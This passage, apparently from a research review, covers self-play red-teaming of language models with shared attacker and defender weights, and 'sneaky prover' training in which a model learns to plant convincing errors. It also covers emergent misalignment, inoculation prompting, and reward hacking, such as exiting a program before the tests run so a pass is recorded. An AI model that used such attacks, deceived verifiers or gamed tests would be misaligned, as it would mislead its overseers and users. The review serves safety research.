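Normalising the two roles' rewards together leaves them unchanged, so most of the training signal reinforces the defender's usual behaviour and discourages the attacker's. Normalising them separately gives the one successful attack three times the weight of each failed one. SRC's centring of verifier scores has a loosely similar effect in the mathematics experiment.

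### What did the shared model achieve?

Liu and colleagues trained five models: Qwen2.5 at three sizes, Llama 3.1 8B, and a copy of that Llama model with its safeguards removed. They tested the models on 14 safety benchmarks, three of which use automated attackers that adapt to the model. They report that training cut attack success by up to 95%.

The largest percentage reductions come from tests the starting model rarely failed. On plainly worded harmful requests, Llama 3.1 8B's failure rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%, a cut of 95%. On a harder set of disguised requests, it fell from 67.5% to 21.4%. The strongest adaptive attack still succeeded against the largest Qwen model 66% of the time, down from 76%.

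They also trained the largest Qwen model only as a defender, against a fixed set of attacks. This resembles training only a helpful prover, which the mathematics experiment did not do. Some versions added ordinary conversation training to preserve the model's general quality.

| Training | Attack success on disguised requests | Win rate against GPT-4o in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 36.9% |
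| Defender only | 51.4% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 21.0% |
| Defender only, with conversation training | 50.5% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with conversation training | 37.2% | 38.1% |

Self-play made the model much harder to attack than defender-only training did. It also made the model worse at conversation, but defender-only training did so almost as much, so the attacker role probably wasn't the main cause. Conversation training restored most or all of the lost ability in both cases, though it made the self-play model somewhat easier to attack. In this setting, at least, a model could practise an opposing role without obviously getting worse at its main one.

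The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of weight sharing, because the defender-only model also faced attacks that never changed. The attacker comparison has the same problem. Self-play produced attacks 17.8% more semantically diverse than those of a model trained only to attack a fixed defender. The attacker-only model used a single tactic for 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic exceeded 30% under self-play. A changing opponent could produce the improvements in both roles without shared weights.

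Wang and colleagues' shared model is further evidence that the two roles can coexist. Self-play reduced the success rates of six attack methods against Qwen2.5-7B from between 38.6% and 94.5% to between 1.3% and 3.0%. The best competing method in their comparison reduced them to between 2.5% and 5.2%.

### Does the attacking skill stay behind the attacker's prompt?

These results show that gating can work on refusals. The same model writes attacks under one prompt and refuses harmful requests under others, including many requests worded unlike anything in training. But refusal tests measure whether a model will help with something harmful, not how well it can get past another model's safeguards.

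Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning to Attack and Defend* that models with their safeguards removed didn't automatically attack well and had to be trained to do so. Willingness to attack is therefore separate from skill at attacking. A skilled model may likewise refuse to attack, and it would then pass every refusal test.

In their main experiments, Liu and colleagues measure attacks that the model writes in the attacker role, but not whether self-play made it a better attacker under ordinary prompts. If a user asked the trained model, with no attacker instruction, to help test another company's chatbot, it might refuse, help about as well as it did before training, or help much better. The defender-only model would make a good control, because it had the same kind of safety training but never practised attacking. If the self-play model gave noticeably better help than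 the control, its attacking skill would have carried over to ordinary prompts.

There is some reason to expect that a model trained in both roles will learn attack skills worth testing for. In *Safety Alignment of LMs*, Paulus and colleagues (2025) trained an attacker and a defender separately, and report that the attacker became a general-purpose red-teaming agent that can probe any target. Bullwinkel and colleagues' attackers also worked on defenders and objectives absent from their training. Those attackers were separate networks trained only to attack, so a shared model may learn less, but the skills it does learn probably work against models other than its own defender.

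A shared model also has to learn when to set its refusals aside. Bullwinkel and colleagues observed that safety-trained reasoning models often recognise an adversarial task and hold back, so part of training their attackers was overcoming this reluctance. In self-play, the same weights have to lose that reluctance under the attacker's prompt and strengthen it under the defender's. The benchmark results suggest that the model manages this on the prompts tested, but they provide much less evidence about prompts that resemble the attacker's instruction without matching it, such as a request to write test questions for a safety team.

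None of this protects against someone who has the weights and the attacker's instruction, because that instruction brings back the attacker role, just as the right text brings back the sneaky prover. Liu and colleagues acknowledge in their impact statement that people could misuse the attack strategies their method generates.

### Giving the roles to separate models

Many groups avoid the problem by training the attacker as a separate network. *TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses an attacker, a defender and an evaluator that judges the answers, and updates one model at a time. Over training, the largest attacker's success rate against one outside model, Qwen3-8B, rose from 21.8% to 67.8%. The largest defender's failure rate on one safety benchmark fell from 31.5% to 4.6%, with little change in its general reasoning. Both roles improved without sharing weights, so a developer could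 release the defender and keep the attacker private.

Bullwinkel and colleagues likewise alternate between updating an attacker and a defender. In *CHASE* (2026), the two started from different models, Hermes-4-14B for the attacker and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for the defender.

The largest example is the OpenAI attacker described in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which was trained with as much computing power as some of the company's largest reinforcement-learning runs. Wallace and colleagues call the method self-play, but the attacker faces a varied population of defender models that train alongside it, so it can't succeed by learning the quirks of one. They report that it found more successful attacks than human red-teamers, and that its skill carried over to models and settings outside its training.

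OpenAI then used GPT-Red to generate adversarial prompts for training GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 practised resisting these attacks, and this part of its training didn't reward it for writing them. Keeping the roles in different models is useful for a developer worried about leakage, but it also means that GPT-5.6's robustness is not evidence of how well a prompt can separate attacker and defender within one network.

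### A separate adapter for each role

Training and storing two full models takes more compute and memory than one. To reduce both, one can freeze a single model and give each role its own adapter, a separate set of LoRA weights. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) proposes this under the name Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play. It argues that shared weights can weaken the game itself, even without leakage.

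La Malfa and colleagues argue that when the attacker and defender share one model, every update changes both, so the attacker can't search freely for the defender's weak points. They say the game can then collapse into "self-consistency", in which the model mostly learns to agree with itself and the defender faces too little pressure.

They also question the theory behind Self-RedTeam. Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium the defender gives a safe answer to every prompt. If some prompt produced an unsafe answer, the attacker could always send that prompt, and the defender would then do better by refusing everything, so this can't be an equilibrium. The proof changes one player while holding the other fixed, which a single set of weights can't do, and the mathematics theorem has the same gap.

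La Malfa and colleagues add that a defender that always refuses can also satisfy the equilibrium condition, so reaching an equilibrium doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. This criticism applies mainly to the theorem. In practice, Self-RedTeam penalises models for refusing harmless requests, and they still answered most of those requests.

In experiments on three sizes of Qwen2.5, the separate adapters matched or beat Self-RedTeam on multiple safety benchmarks, with the clearest gains in the smaller models. La Malfa and colleagues also report that the separately trained attackers had a success rate about 10% higher than Self-RedTeam's when the two methods' attackers and defenders faced each other, and about 15% higher when both methods' attackers targeted the same untrained model.

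That fits the idea that sharing a model holds the attacker back, but the two methods also differ in which weights they train. Self-RedTeam updates all of the model's weights, while the rival method freezes them and trains small adapters. The right control would be a single adapter shared by both roles. Park and colleagues made that kind of comparison on question answering, but their two roles were cooperating.

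La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, extended the method to longer conversations. The team included two researchers who had worked on Self-RedTeam. When attack success falls during self-play, either the defender has improved or the attacker has got worse, so they paired trained and untrained versions of each role. These are the attack success rates over 1,040 harmful goals:

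| | Untrained defender | Trained defender |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 18.6% | 8.2% |
| Trained attacker | 23.5% | 10.9% |

The trained attacker adapter succeeded more often against either defender, and the trained defender adapter was harder for either attacker to beat. But the trained defender also refused 7.4% of harmless requests, up from 2.1%.

The designs differ in whether a released defender would carry weights that training had rewarded for attacking:

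| Method | Where the attacker's training goes | Part of the defender's weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | All the weights of one model | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues | One shared model | Yes |
| La Malfa and colleagues | An adapter for the attacker | No, if the developer removes that adapter |
| Tan and colleagues | A separate attacker model | No |
| Wallace and colleagues | A separate attacker model | No |

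### How strongly do the two roles pull against each other?

*Reflections and Fragments* measures the conflict directly in an appendix, using gradients. A role's gradient has one number per weight and gives the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise that role's reward fastest. If the attacker's and defender's gradients point in opposing directions, a shared network can't follow both.

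Suppose a network has only two weights, and the attacker's gradient is (3, 4) while the defender's is (3, −4). Both gradients would increase the first weight, but the attacker's would increase the second and the defender's would decrease it. Their dot product is 3 × 3 + 4 × (−4) = −7, and each has a length of 5, so the cosine between them is −7 / (5 × 5) = −0.28. A cosine of 1 means the two gradients point in the same direction, 0 means their directions are unrelated, and −1 means they point in opposite directions.

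When training improves only the defender, a step of 0.01 times the defender's gradient changes the attacker's expected reward by about 0.01 × (−7), or −0.07. Applying both updates together gives (6, 0), which has a squared length of 36. Two perpendicular updates of the same lengths would give 50, so the conflict between the updates reduces the squared length by 28%.

La Malfa and colleagues calculated these cosines for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 250 harmful goals and 250 harmless prompts. They did it in three ways.

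| Who played the roles, and which weights the gradients cover | Average cosine | Conversations with a negative cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model in both roles, shared weights | −0.0083 | 66% |
| Trained adapters in the two roles, shared weights | −0.0062 | 65% |
| Trained adapters in the two roles, each role's own adapter weights | −0.0001 | 53% |

When the attacker and defender shared weights, their gradients conflicted slightly but consistently. For gradients with over a billion entries, chance alone would typically produce a cosine about 0.003 from zero. Over the 500 conversations, the average cosine was clearly below zero, and about two-thirds of the conversations had a negative cosine rather than the expected half. The conflict cancelled about 0.9% of the combined update, compared with 28% in the example.

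Two controls support the result. When the team paired the attacker's gradient from one harmful conversation with the defender's from another, the average cosine was +0.001, so the conflict comes from the two roles playing the same game, not from some fixed difference between them. When the team ignored the rewards and made each role's own text more likely, the cosine rose to +0.059, so the conflict comes from the opposing rewards.

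That positive figure is about six times as large as the conflict on harmful prompts. It means that learning to write more like the attacker tends to make the model write more like the defender too, so both roles seem to draw on much of the same machinery. But much of this could be overlap in vocabulary and subject, since the two sides are discussing the same topic. The figure therefore doesn't show that they share an ability to attack.

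The near-zero cosine for the adapters is limited evidence about whether the roles conflict, because the team compared the two adapters position by position, and matching positions in separately trained adapters may not do the same job. The middle row shows that the roles' aims still opposed each other in the same conversations. Separate adapters guarantee that an update to one can't overwrite the other, but the roles still influence each other through the conversations, because a better attacker changes what the defender trains on.

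The size of the conflict also depends on the reward. When La Malfa and colleagues replaced their turn-by-turn rewards with a single verdict at the end, the cosine on harmful prompts went from −0.010 to −0.057. They measured only one model family, and the first row describes the model before any self-play, so it shows the direction of a shared network's early updates but not whether the conflict grows or fades over a full run. Liu and colleagues' models learned both roles with shared weights, so a small conflict evidently doesn't prevent learning.

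### What carries over to helpful and sneaky provers?

The measurement makes it more plausible that weight sharing contributed to the late fall in the helpful prover's accuracy, but it doesn't show how much, because the prover's two roles are related differently. An attacker and a defender write different kinds of text and have almost entirely opposed rewards, whereas the helpful and sneaky provers write the same kind of text and much of SRC pushes them towards the same goal. The provers' gradients might agree on style and presentation and conflict only on whether the answer should be right.

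The same calculation could test this. Measuring the cosine at several points in a prover round would show whether the conflict grows when the helpful prover's accuracy starts to fall. Measuring it separately on convincing and unconvincing solutions would show where the roles agree. If the cosine stayed positive throughout, over-optimisation against the verifier would become the more likely explanation.

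Self-RedTeam also gives a shared skill more time to build up than the mathematics experiment does, because Liu and colleagues train one model continuously, without resets. If the attacking skill did not leak outside the attacker role after continuous training, that would be mildly reassuring about a prover trained for a single round, though attacking and sneaky proving may behave differently.

Separate adapters look like a practical option for prover–verifier training. A developer could train a helpful adapter and a sneaky adapter over one frozen model, then delete the sneaky one before release. Anyone who added the "dishonest mode" paragraph would then get the original model's ability to mislead, plus whatever the helpful adapter had learned about pleasing the verifier, but not what the sneaky adapter had learned. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky-only provers show that a prover can learn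 the sneaky role without the helpful one.

The two provers could drift into different styles, and the verifier could then return to the shortcut of judging solutions by which prover wrote them. Kirchner and colleagues' small classifier would show whether the provers' styles had diverged.

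## Does misbehaviour trained under one prompt stay behind that prompt?

Deleting a sneaky adapter before release is worthwhile only if the sneaky behaviour might otherwise appear without its prompt. Neither the mathematics experiment nor the red-teaming experiments tested for this on tasks far from those the models trained on. Researchers have often tested for it by fine-tuning finished models on examples of one narrow kind of misbehaviour, then asking them about other subjects with and without the training prompt.

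### From insecure code to bad advice

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer programming requests with insecure code that users had not asked for and were not warned about. The model then misbehaved on questions unrelated to programming. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) recounts that it praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. Betley and colleagues named this spread emergent misalignment. About 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, rising to 65% when the questions were worded like a coding task.

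Betley and colleagues also trained a control model on the same insecure code, but in these examples the users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. This model didn't become broadly misaligned. They suggest that the request already explains the bad code, so the examples don't imply that the assistant is malicious.

A trigger can also confine the misbehaviour. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on 6,000 requests answered with insecure code and 6,000 answered with secure code, and put a special marker in the requests that got insecure code. The model gave misaligned answers when the marker was present and aligned answers otherwise. Training helpful and sneaky provers together similarly uses one set of weights, equal numbers of good and bad examples, and a piece of text that marks which is which.

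### How narrow is the gate?

A model trained to misbehave only under one trigger may also misbehave under others. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which the fish dishes contained a poisonous ingredient and the other dishes were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, the model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, such as how to make a quick buck. When asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, it gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. The rate was 8.7% for a user bored on a fishing trip and 0% for a user bored on a road trip.

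Neither question is about recipes, so the training spread in two ways. The cue widened from fish dishes to the sea in general, and the behaviour widened from poisoned recipes to other bad advice. The team calls this conditional misalignment, and found it in several other set-ups:

| What the model trained on | Cue in the test | Misaligned without the cue | Misaligned with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
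| GPT-4o: 90% insecure code, 10% ordinary conversation | Answer formatted as a Python string | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code, then 10,000 ordinary conversations | Answer formatted as a Python string | Near zero | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for teaching and similar purposes | Question framed as class material | Near zero | 7.1% |

A small share of ordinary conversation hid the misbehaviour from a standard test without removing it. Later ordinary training removed most of it, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to remove misbehaviour from a sneaky prover.

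The last row matters most here because it revisits the control that seemed safe in 2025. The test prompt said that the user was preparing materials for a class and that the answer would contain no intentional errors. Although this meant the opposite of the training requests, it looked enough like them to bring out misaligned answers. The effect depended on the model, since GPT-4o trained on the same data gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time.

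The equivalent test for a sneaky prover would be a prompt in which a teacher asks for a worked solution, either with a mistake for pupils to find or with no mistakes. Testing the model only under the helpful prompt would miss both cases.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

If a request can account for bad behaviour, a developer can deliberately add an instruction during training that asks for that behaviour. When the developer removes the instruction at test time, the model shows much less of the behaviour than if it had been trained on the same answers without the instruction. Two teams proposed this method in October 2025 and agreed to call it inoculation prompting.

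Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally, the model would learn both habits, but when every training example included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", it later answered in English and often in capitals. A single instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", also greatly reduced emergent misalignment from three data sets, including one of insecure code.

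*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea in four settings: cheating on coding tests, relying on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews, agreeing with wrong answers and writing toxic replies. In each, at least some instructions reduced the bad behaviour without much loss of the useful skill. In the coding task, Qwen 2 7B was trained only on answers that cheated the tests, but with two of the four instructions it solved more problems properly than it had before training.

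Later work has measured larger effects. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that a strong instruction cut emergent misalignment in three 6.9-billion-parameter models from 6.6–7.3% to 0.2–0.3%. Some of that protection lasted even when the instruction was present during testing.

### Why would this work?

The usual explanation is that fine-tuning changes a model more when the training answer was unlikely. Suppose the model would give a certain wrong answer 1% of the time under an ordinary prompt and 50% of the time under a prompt that asks for it. Its loss on that answer is −ln 0.01, or 4.6, in the first case and −ln 0.5, or 0.69, in the second. The upward push on the answer's score is proportional to one minus the answer's probability, which is 0.99 under the ordinary prompt and 0.5 under the other. Training under the prompt that asks for the wrong answer should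 therefore change the model's general behaviour less.

Several experiments fit this account. Tan and colleagues found that a placebo instruction, worded much like an effective one but without mentioning the bad behaviour, didn't prevent emergent misalignment. They also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, after which the instruction "You are Bob" protected it against learning to speak Spanish. Wichers and colleagues found that the more strongly an instruction brought out the bad behaviour before training, the better it tended to protect the model, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases.

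The fifth case does not fit the theory well. None of the instructions made the untrained Qwen 2 model cheat, but some of them still protected it. A single example of cheating in the prompt also did not make another model cheat, but it protected that model well.

A competing explanation is that the model may associate whatever it learns, good or bad, with text that was always present in training. Riché and Warncke, in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that a fixed prompt with arbitrary wording can keep a learned habit from appearing when the prompt is absent. Rewording the training prompt from example to example weakened this association, but then both kinds of habit appeared more often without the prompt. The placebo results suggest that the prompt's wording matters too, so the protection probably has both causes.

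One researcher who worked on the project has since changed their mind about the mechanism. In the online discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, they argued that the instruction works by making the model behave worse than the training data, so training creates no pressure to strengthen its bad behaviour. On this view, an instruction that asks for less misbehaviour than the data contains would give little protection.

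### Where inoculation fails

Inoculation depends on the original model producing the behaviour when asked. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, trained a model to answer in French written in a cipher, hoping it would learn the French but not the cipher. The original model couldn't write the cipher on request, so no instruction could make the cipher unsurprising, and inoculation failed to stop the model from learning it. Inoculation also failed for hate speech, which the model refused to write when asked.

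Inoculation prompting can also give only partial protection. Tan and colleagues found that the "malicious, evil" instruction kept models from becoming broadly misaligned, but the models still showed the narrow behaviour they had trained on, even when the instruction was absent. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely learned to correct a user's false claim, which takes more than not agreeing with it. In one of Wichers and colleagues' tests, changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" greatly weakened the protection. Their preliminary runs suggest that longer training weakens it as well.

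Inoculation also creates new triggers for the misbehaviour. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on answers that matched Hitler's biography, with the inoculating instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time when questions used the training format. After inoculation, seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time with no instruction, but the rate was close to 100% with the instruction. Some models also called themselves Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters.

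A different instruction suppressed the persona in every run, and only very similar prompts brought it back. The team therefore treats these results as examples of what can happen, not as estimates of a typical rate.

### Is the study-aid paragraph a form of inoculation?

Like an inoculation prompt, the paragraph that turns a helpful prover into a sneaky one asks for flawed work and gives an innocent reason for it. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduces a comparable prompt for models that cheat on coding tests. That prompt tells the model that cheating will help developers test their training environments, and adds that "Reward hacking is considered helpful, aligned behavior in this case."

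Nobody has tested the sneaky paragraph as an inoculation prompt, so what follows is an inference from these other experiments.

The prompt paragraph that asks for an error probably protects against a general willingness to give wrong answers. The model can plant an error on request, so an error is unsurprising when the paragraph asks for one. The joint training also rewards right answers when the paragraph is missing, which most inoculation experiments don't do. In a loosely similar experiment, Tan and colleagues trained a model on half Spanish and half French answers, and added an instruction to speak Spanish to the Spanish half only. Without the instruction, the model reliably answered in French.

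The protection is less likely to cover the skill of making errors convincing, which the early sneaky solutions mostly lacked. Learning what a particular verifier overlooks is closer to learning the cipher, because prompting a model to use that knowledge doesn't supply it. The paragraph could therefore confine wrong answers to the sneaky prompt but do little to contain what the model has learned about persuading a weak reader.

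The prompt may not need to give an innocent reason for the misbehaviour. The "malicious, evil" instruction gives none and still worked, so Kim and Lee's openly deceptive prompt might contain the behaviour about as well as the study-aid version. But it could also make the model behave worse in the sneaky role. Dubiński and colleagues found that an inoculation prompt could bring out broad misalignment, well beyond the behaviour in the training examples. A sneaky prover might likewise give bad advice on other subjects whenever the sneaky paragraph is present.

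The helpful role's gains may also depend on the training prompt. Kirchner and colleagues used fixed wording for that role too, and Riché and Warncke's result suggests that some of its clear writing might disappear under a different system prompt.

### When the model learns from its own attempts

Most of these experiments trained models to imitate answers that someone else had written, while provers learn by reinforcement from their own answers. Dubiński and colleagues came closer to prover training by having models write their own training answers. Their system prompt asked for obviously incorrect answers to trivia questions and truthful, helpful answers to everything else, which is the closest the fine-tuning work comes to the sneaky role.

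GPT-4.1 trained on its own wrong answers showed no misalignment on unrelated questions when the system prompt was similar or opposite in meaning to the training prompt. Under the training prompt itself, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% when it had trained on another model's answers. Training a model on its own answers also substantially reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B.

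Reasoning before answering seems to reduce misalignment. When DeepSeek-V3.1 trained on wrong answers with the reasoning behind them, misalignment under the training prompt was 3.1%, compared with 6.3% when it trained on the same answers without the reasoning. The team suggests that the reasoning works as a longer inoculation, because it spells out that the user wanted a wrong answer. The sneaky prover had nowhere to state such a reason, because everything it wrote went to the verifier.

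### Anthropic's study of cheating in reinforcement learning

Most of the evidence from full reinforcement learning comes from Anthropic. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues taught models ways to cheat on coding tasks, through either the prompt or specially written documents, then trained them on tasks where the cheats worked. One cheat was to exit the program before the tests ran, so the system recorded a pass. The models learned to cheat and then misbehaved in unrelated evaluations.

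Dubiński and colleagues report that, in Anthropic's experiments, ordinary safety training afterwards brought misalignment down to zero in conversation, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent. Inoculation during the reinforcement learning reduced the spread of misalignment by 75% to 90%. Anthropic's team used the same prompt when the model wrote its answers and when it trained on them. Adding the prompt to finished answers and then training the model to imitate them didn't prevent the spread.

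Anthropic has since adopted the method, and its risk reports describe using it to train Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026). The paper also cites work showing that the method gives only partial protection against cheating during reinforcement learning. One reason may be that a model told to cheat tries it more often and so finds more ways to do it, a drawback that Riché and colleagues list.

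Outside researchers have had trouble reproducing the spread. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) repeated the study at the UK AI Security Institute with four openly available models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. When the prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, all four learned to cheat under most settings.

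Misconduct elsewhere was much less consistent. Two runs of one 7-billion-parameter model, trained on documents about the cheats, misbehaved 65% and 39% of the time on a test called Frame Colleague, and between 2.5% and 10% of the time on the other three tests. Some of this misconduct may not come from cheating, because a control model that had no chance to cheat also drifted towards misalignment.

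The team's test of inoculation was inconclusive. They trained the smallest model six times, each with a different ending to the prompt, and it learned to cheat every time. The highest rates on two of the misconduct tests came from runs with inoculation prompts, the opposite of what Anthropic found. But each prompt had only one run, and the team used a training penalty that they later thought makes misalignment less likely.

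Golechha and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the weaker spread. With only three cheats available, a model can memorise them instead of developing a general habit of cheating. Smaller open models may also associate cheating less strongly with wrongdoing, or have a weaker sense of themselves as the one cheating. If so, sneaky mathematics should spread less than most kinds of misbehaviour, because a wrong sum in an exercise has little connection with malice. On the other hand, checkability training keeps teaching the verifier to catch old tricks, which leaves the model less to memorise.

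### Able to cheat, but not inclined to

A model's skill at cheating can differ from its willingness to cheat, as in red-teaming. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an experiment that measured both. The team built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit, fine-tuned models on 13 of those kinds and tested them on the other 13.

| Model | Exploits found when asked to look | Exploits used when not asked |
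|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 32B | About 35% | Below 5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | About 35% | About 25% |

The Qwen and GPT-OSS models were equally good at cheating when asked, but Qwen looked almost harmless when it wasn't asked to cheat. Qwen would pass a test of whether misbehaviour appears only when prompted, and GPT-OSS would fail it.

The experiment doesn't show that Qwen models generally limit new skills to the prompt they were trained under. Fine-tuning mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked, and the comparison covers only two model families. EleutherAI's team suspects that the inclination to use exploits changes more slowly in Qwen models, which would also explain why they were slow to start cheating in reinforcement learning. If so, longer training might still change it.

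### How reward under one prompt changes answers under another

Fine-tuning results show that leakage happens but reveal little about how. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, studied the mechanism in a system small enough for them to calculate every probability. A tiny network answers 64 multiplication problems, and a faulty verifier accepts the right answer to each problem plus one wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same wrong answer while keeping the verifier's number of errors fixed.

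The calculation behind their result is short. Suppose an accepted answer earns 1, a rejected one earns 0, and training compares each reward with the average pass rate V. A wrong answer then gets a push of 1 − V on every problem where the verifier accepts it, and −V on every problem where the verifier rejects it. If a share u of the problems accepts the answer, and the model is equally likely to give it on all of them, the average push is

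u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

If V is 0.5, a wrong answer accepted on 48 of the 64 problems gets a push of +0.25, and one accepted on 16 gets −0.25. If the pass rate later rises to 0.8, even the first answer gets −0.05. All 64 problems use the same weights, so the pushes from one problem affect the others.

The experiments broadly followed this pattern. Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this to 2.5% when every problem had its own wrong answer. When all 64 problems shared one wrong answer, the average after training was 16.0%, though this depended heavily on one of the ten runs, and the median was 11%. With a larger learning rate, cheating on the shared answer rose sharply in all ten runs.

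As a control, Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, starting from the same weights. Each doubling of the number of problems with the same wrong answer then raised the share of wrong answers by only about 0.2 percentage points, compared with 2.1 points when the problems shared weights. So the problems affected one another through the shared weights.

That comparison is the kind of control the mathematics experiment lacks, with role prompts in place of multiplication problems. As an illustration, suppose the sneaky role makes a certain kind of slip in 40% of its solutions and the helpful role in 10%. Let the push be +0.5 where the slip pays and −0.5 where it doesn't, and let g be the fraction of a push under one role that carries over to the other. Leaving out every other influence, the push on the slip under the helpful prompt is

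−0.5 × 0.10 + g × 0.5 × 0.40 = −0.05 + 0.2g

The slip leaks into the helpful role if g is above 0.25. The leak is limited because the helpful role loses more reward the more often it makes the slip. With g at 0.5 and the sneaky rate held at 40%, the pushes balance when the helpful role makes the slip 20% of the time. A network that learns to keep the two prompts apart will have a smaller g. Nobody has measured g for a prover, and the setting of Li and colleagues is far from a prover's, with two-token answers, about 100,000 weights and wrong answers that the team planted in advance.

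### Which conditions are present in sneaky-prover training?

| Condition | Effect seen elsewhere | Present in sneaky-prover training? |
|---|---|---|
| Good examples of the same task without the cue | Favours gating | Yes, on about half of the problems |
| A prompt that asks for the behaviour | Favours gating | Yes |
| Learning from the model's own answers | Weakens broad misbehaviour in some models | Yes |
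| Reward for an error under one prompt and a penalty under the other | Resists leakage, if the error appears under both | Yes, but SRC sometimes prefers a convincing error |
| A skill the model can't show on request | Favours leakage | Probably, for subtle errors |
| Later prompts that look like the training prompt | Reopen the gate | Likely in use, since teachers do ask for flawed examples |

Joint training has most of the conditions that help keep misbehaviour behind its prompt, so wrong answers are probably rare under the helpful prompt. They are more likely under prompts that resemble the sneaky one, and the skill of writing convincing errors is the part most likely to be available under any prompt. A prover trained only in the sneaky role lacks the good examples and the penalty, so its misbehaviour is the most likely to spread to other prompts. Riché and colleagues' adapter method might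 help contain the skill of writing convincing errors. They train one adapter on the bad behaviour alone, freeze it and keep it attached while a second adapter learns the wanted task, then discard the first. In their cipher test, this stopped the model from reliably learning a skill that no prompt could have inoculated against, and it left fewer unexpected triggers than inoculation prompting did.

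## Do the two roles share internal features?

Researchers would have to examine a prover's internal activity to find out whether its helpful and sneaky roles share the ability to write convincing errors, because they can't tell from its answers alone. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a study like this on a model trained in a prover–verifier game. The closest evidence comes from models that researchers fine-tuned on bad answers, rewarded for lying to some users, or prompted to deceive.

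### Tools for looking inside a model

As a model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and look for directions that correspond to some property of the text or the task.

A linear probe is a classifier that predicts one property from the activations of a frozen model. It multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. With weights (2, −1) and activations (3, 4), the score is 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. Researchers usually report a probe's success as an AUC, the measure Kirchner and colleagues used for their discriminator. An AUC below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank examples in the wrong order.

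A probe may detect information that the model never uses. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the activations and see what happens, as the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) explains. One way is to add a steering direction to the activations. Suppose the activations average (3, 1) on dishonest answers and (1, 1) on honest ones. The steering direction is the difference, (2, 0). If adding a multiple of it while the model writes makes the answers more dishonest, and subtracting it makes them less so, the direction affects behaviour. Anthropic's persona vectors (2025) are steering directions for character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method can find one from just a written description of the trait.

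Both methods require someone to choose the property in advance, but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Each direction is called a feature, and researchers interpret it by reading the texts that activate it most. SAE features are easier to interpret than raw activations, but *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports no clear improvement in lie detection from using them in Gemma-2-27B.

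Researchers can also run a model on the same prompts before and after training and look for features whose activity changed. Checkability training suits this comparison well because the prover starts every round from the same weights, so the original model can serve as the reference for every prover.

### Wrong answers can strengthen an existing persona

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) compared models before and after training to explain why training on bad examples from a narrow domain makes a model misbehave broadly. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong answers in eight subjects, including mathematics. Using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features, they picked out 1,000 features that had become more active, tested those by steering, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

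The most influential feature, called the "toxic persona", activates on toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed such answers. The change in its activity perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns many characters during pretraining, and that fine-tuning on wrong answers strengthens the characters that make those answers more likely, along with the rest of those characters' behaviour. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found a similar pattern in four open-weight models. Training strengthened features for deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened features for the assistant's identity. Steering single features made aligned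 models misbehave up to 62% of the time.

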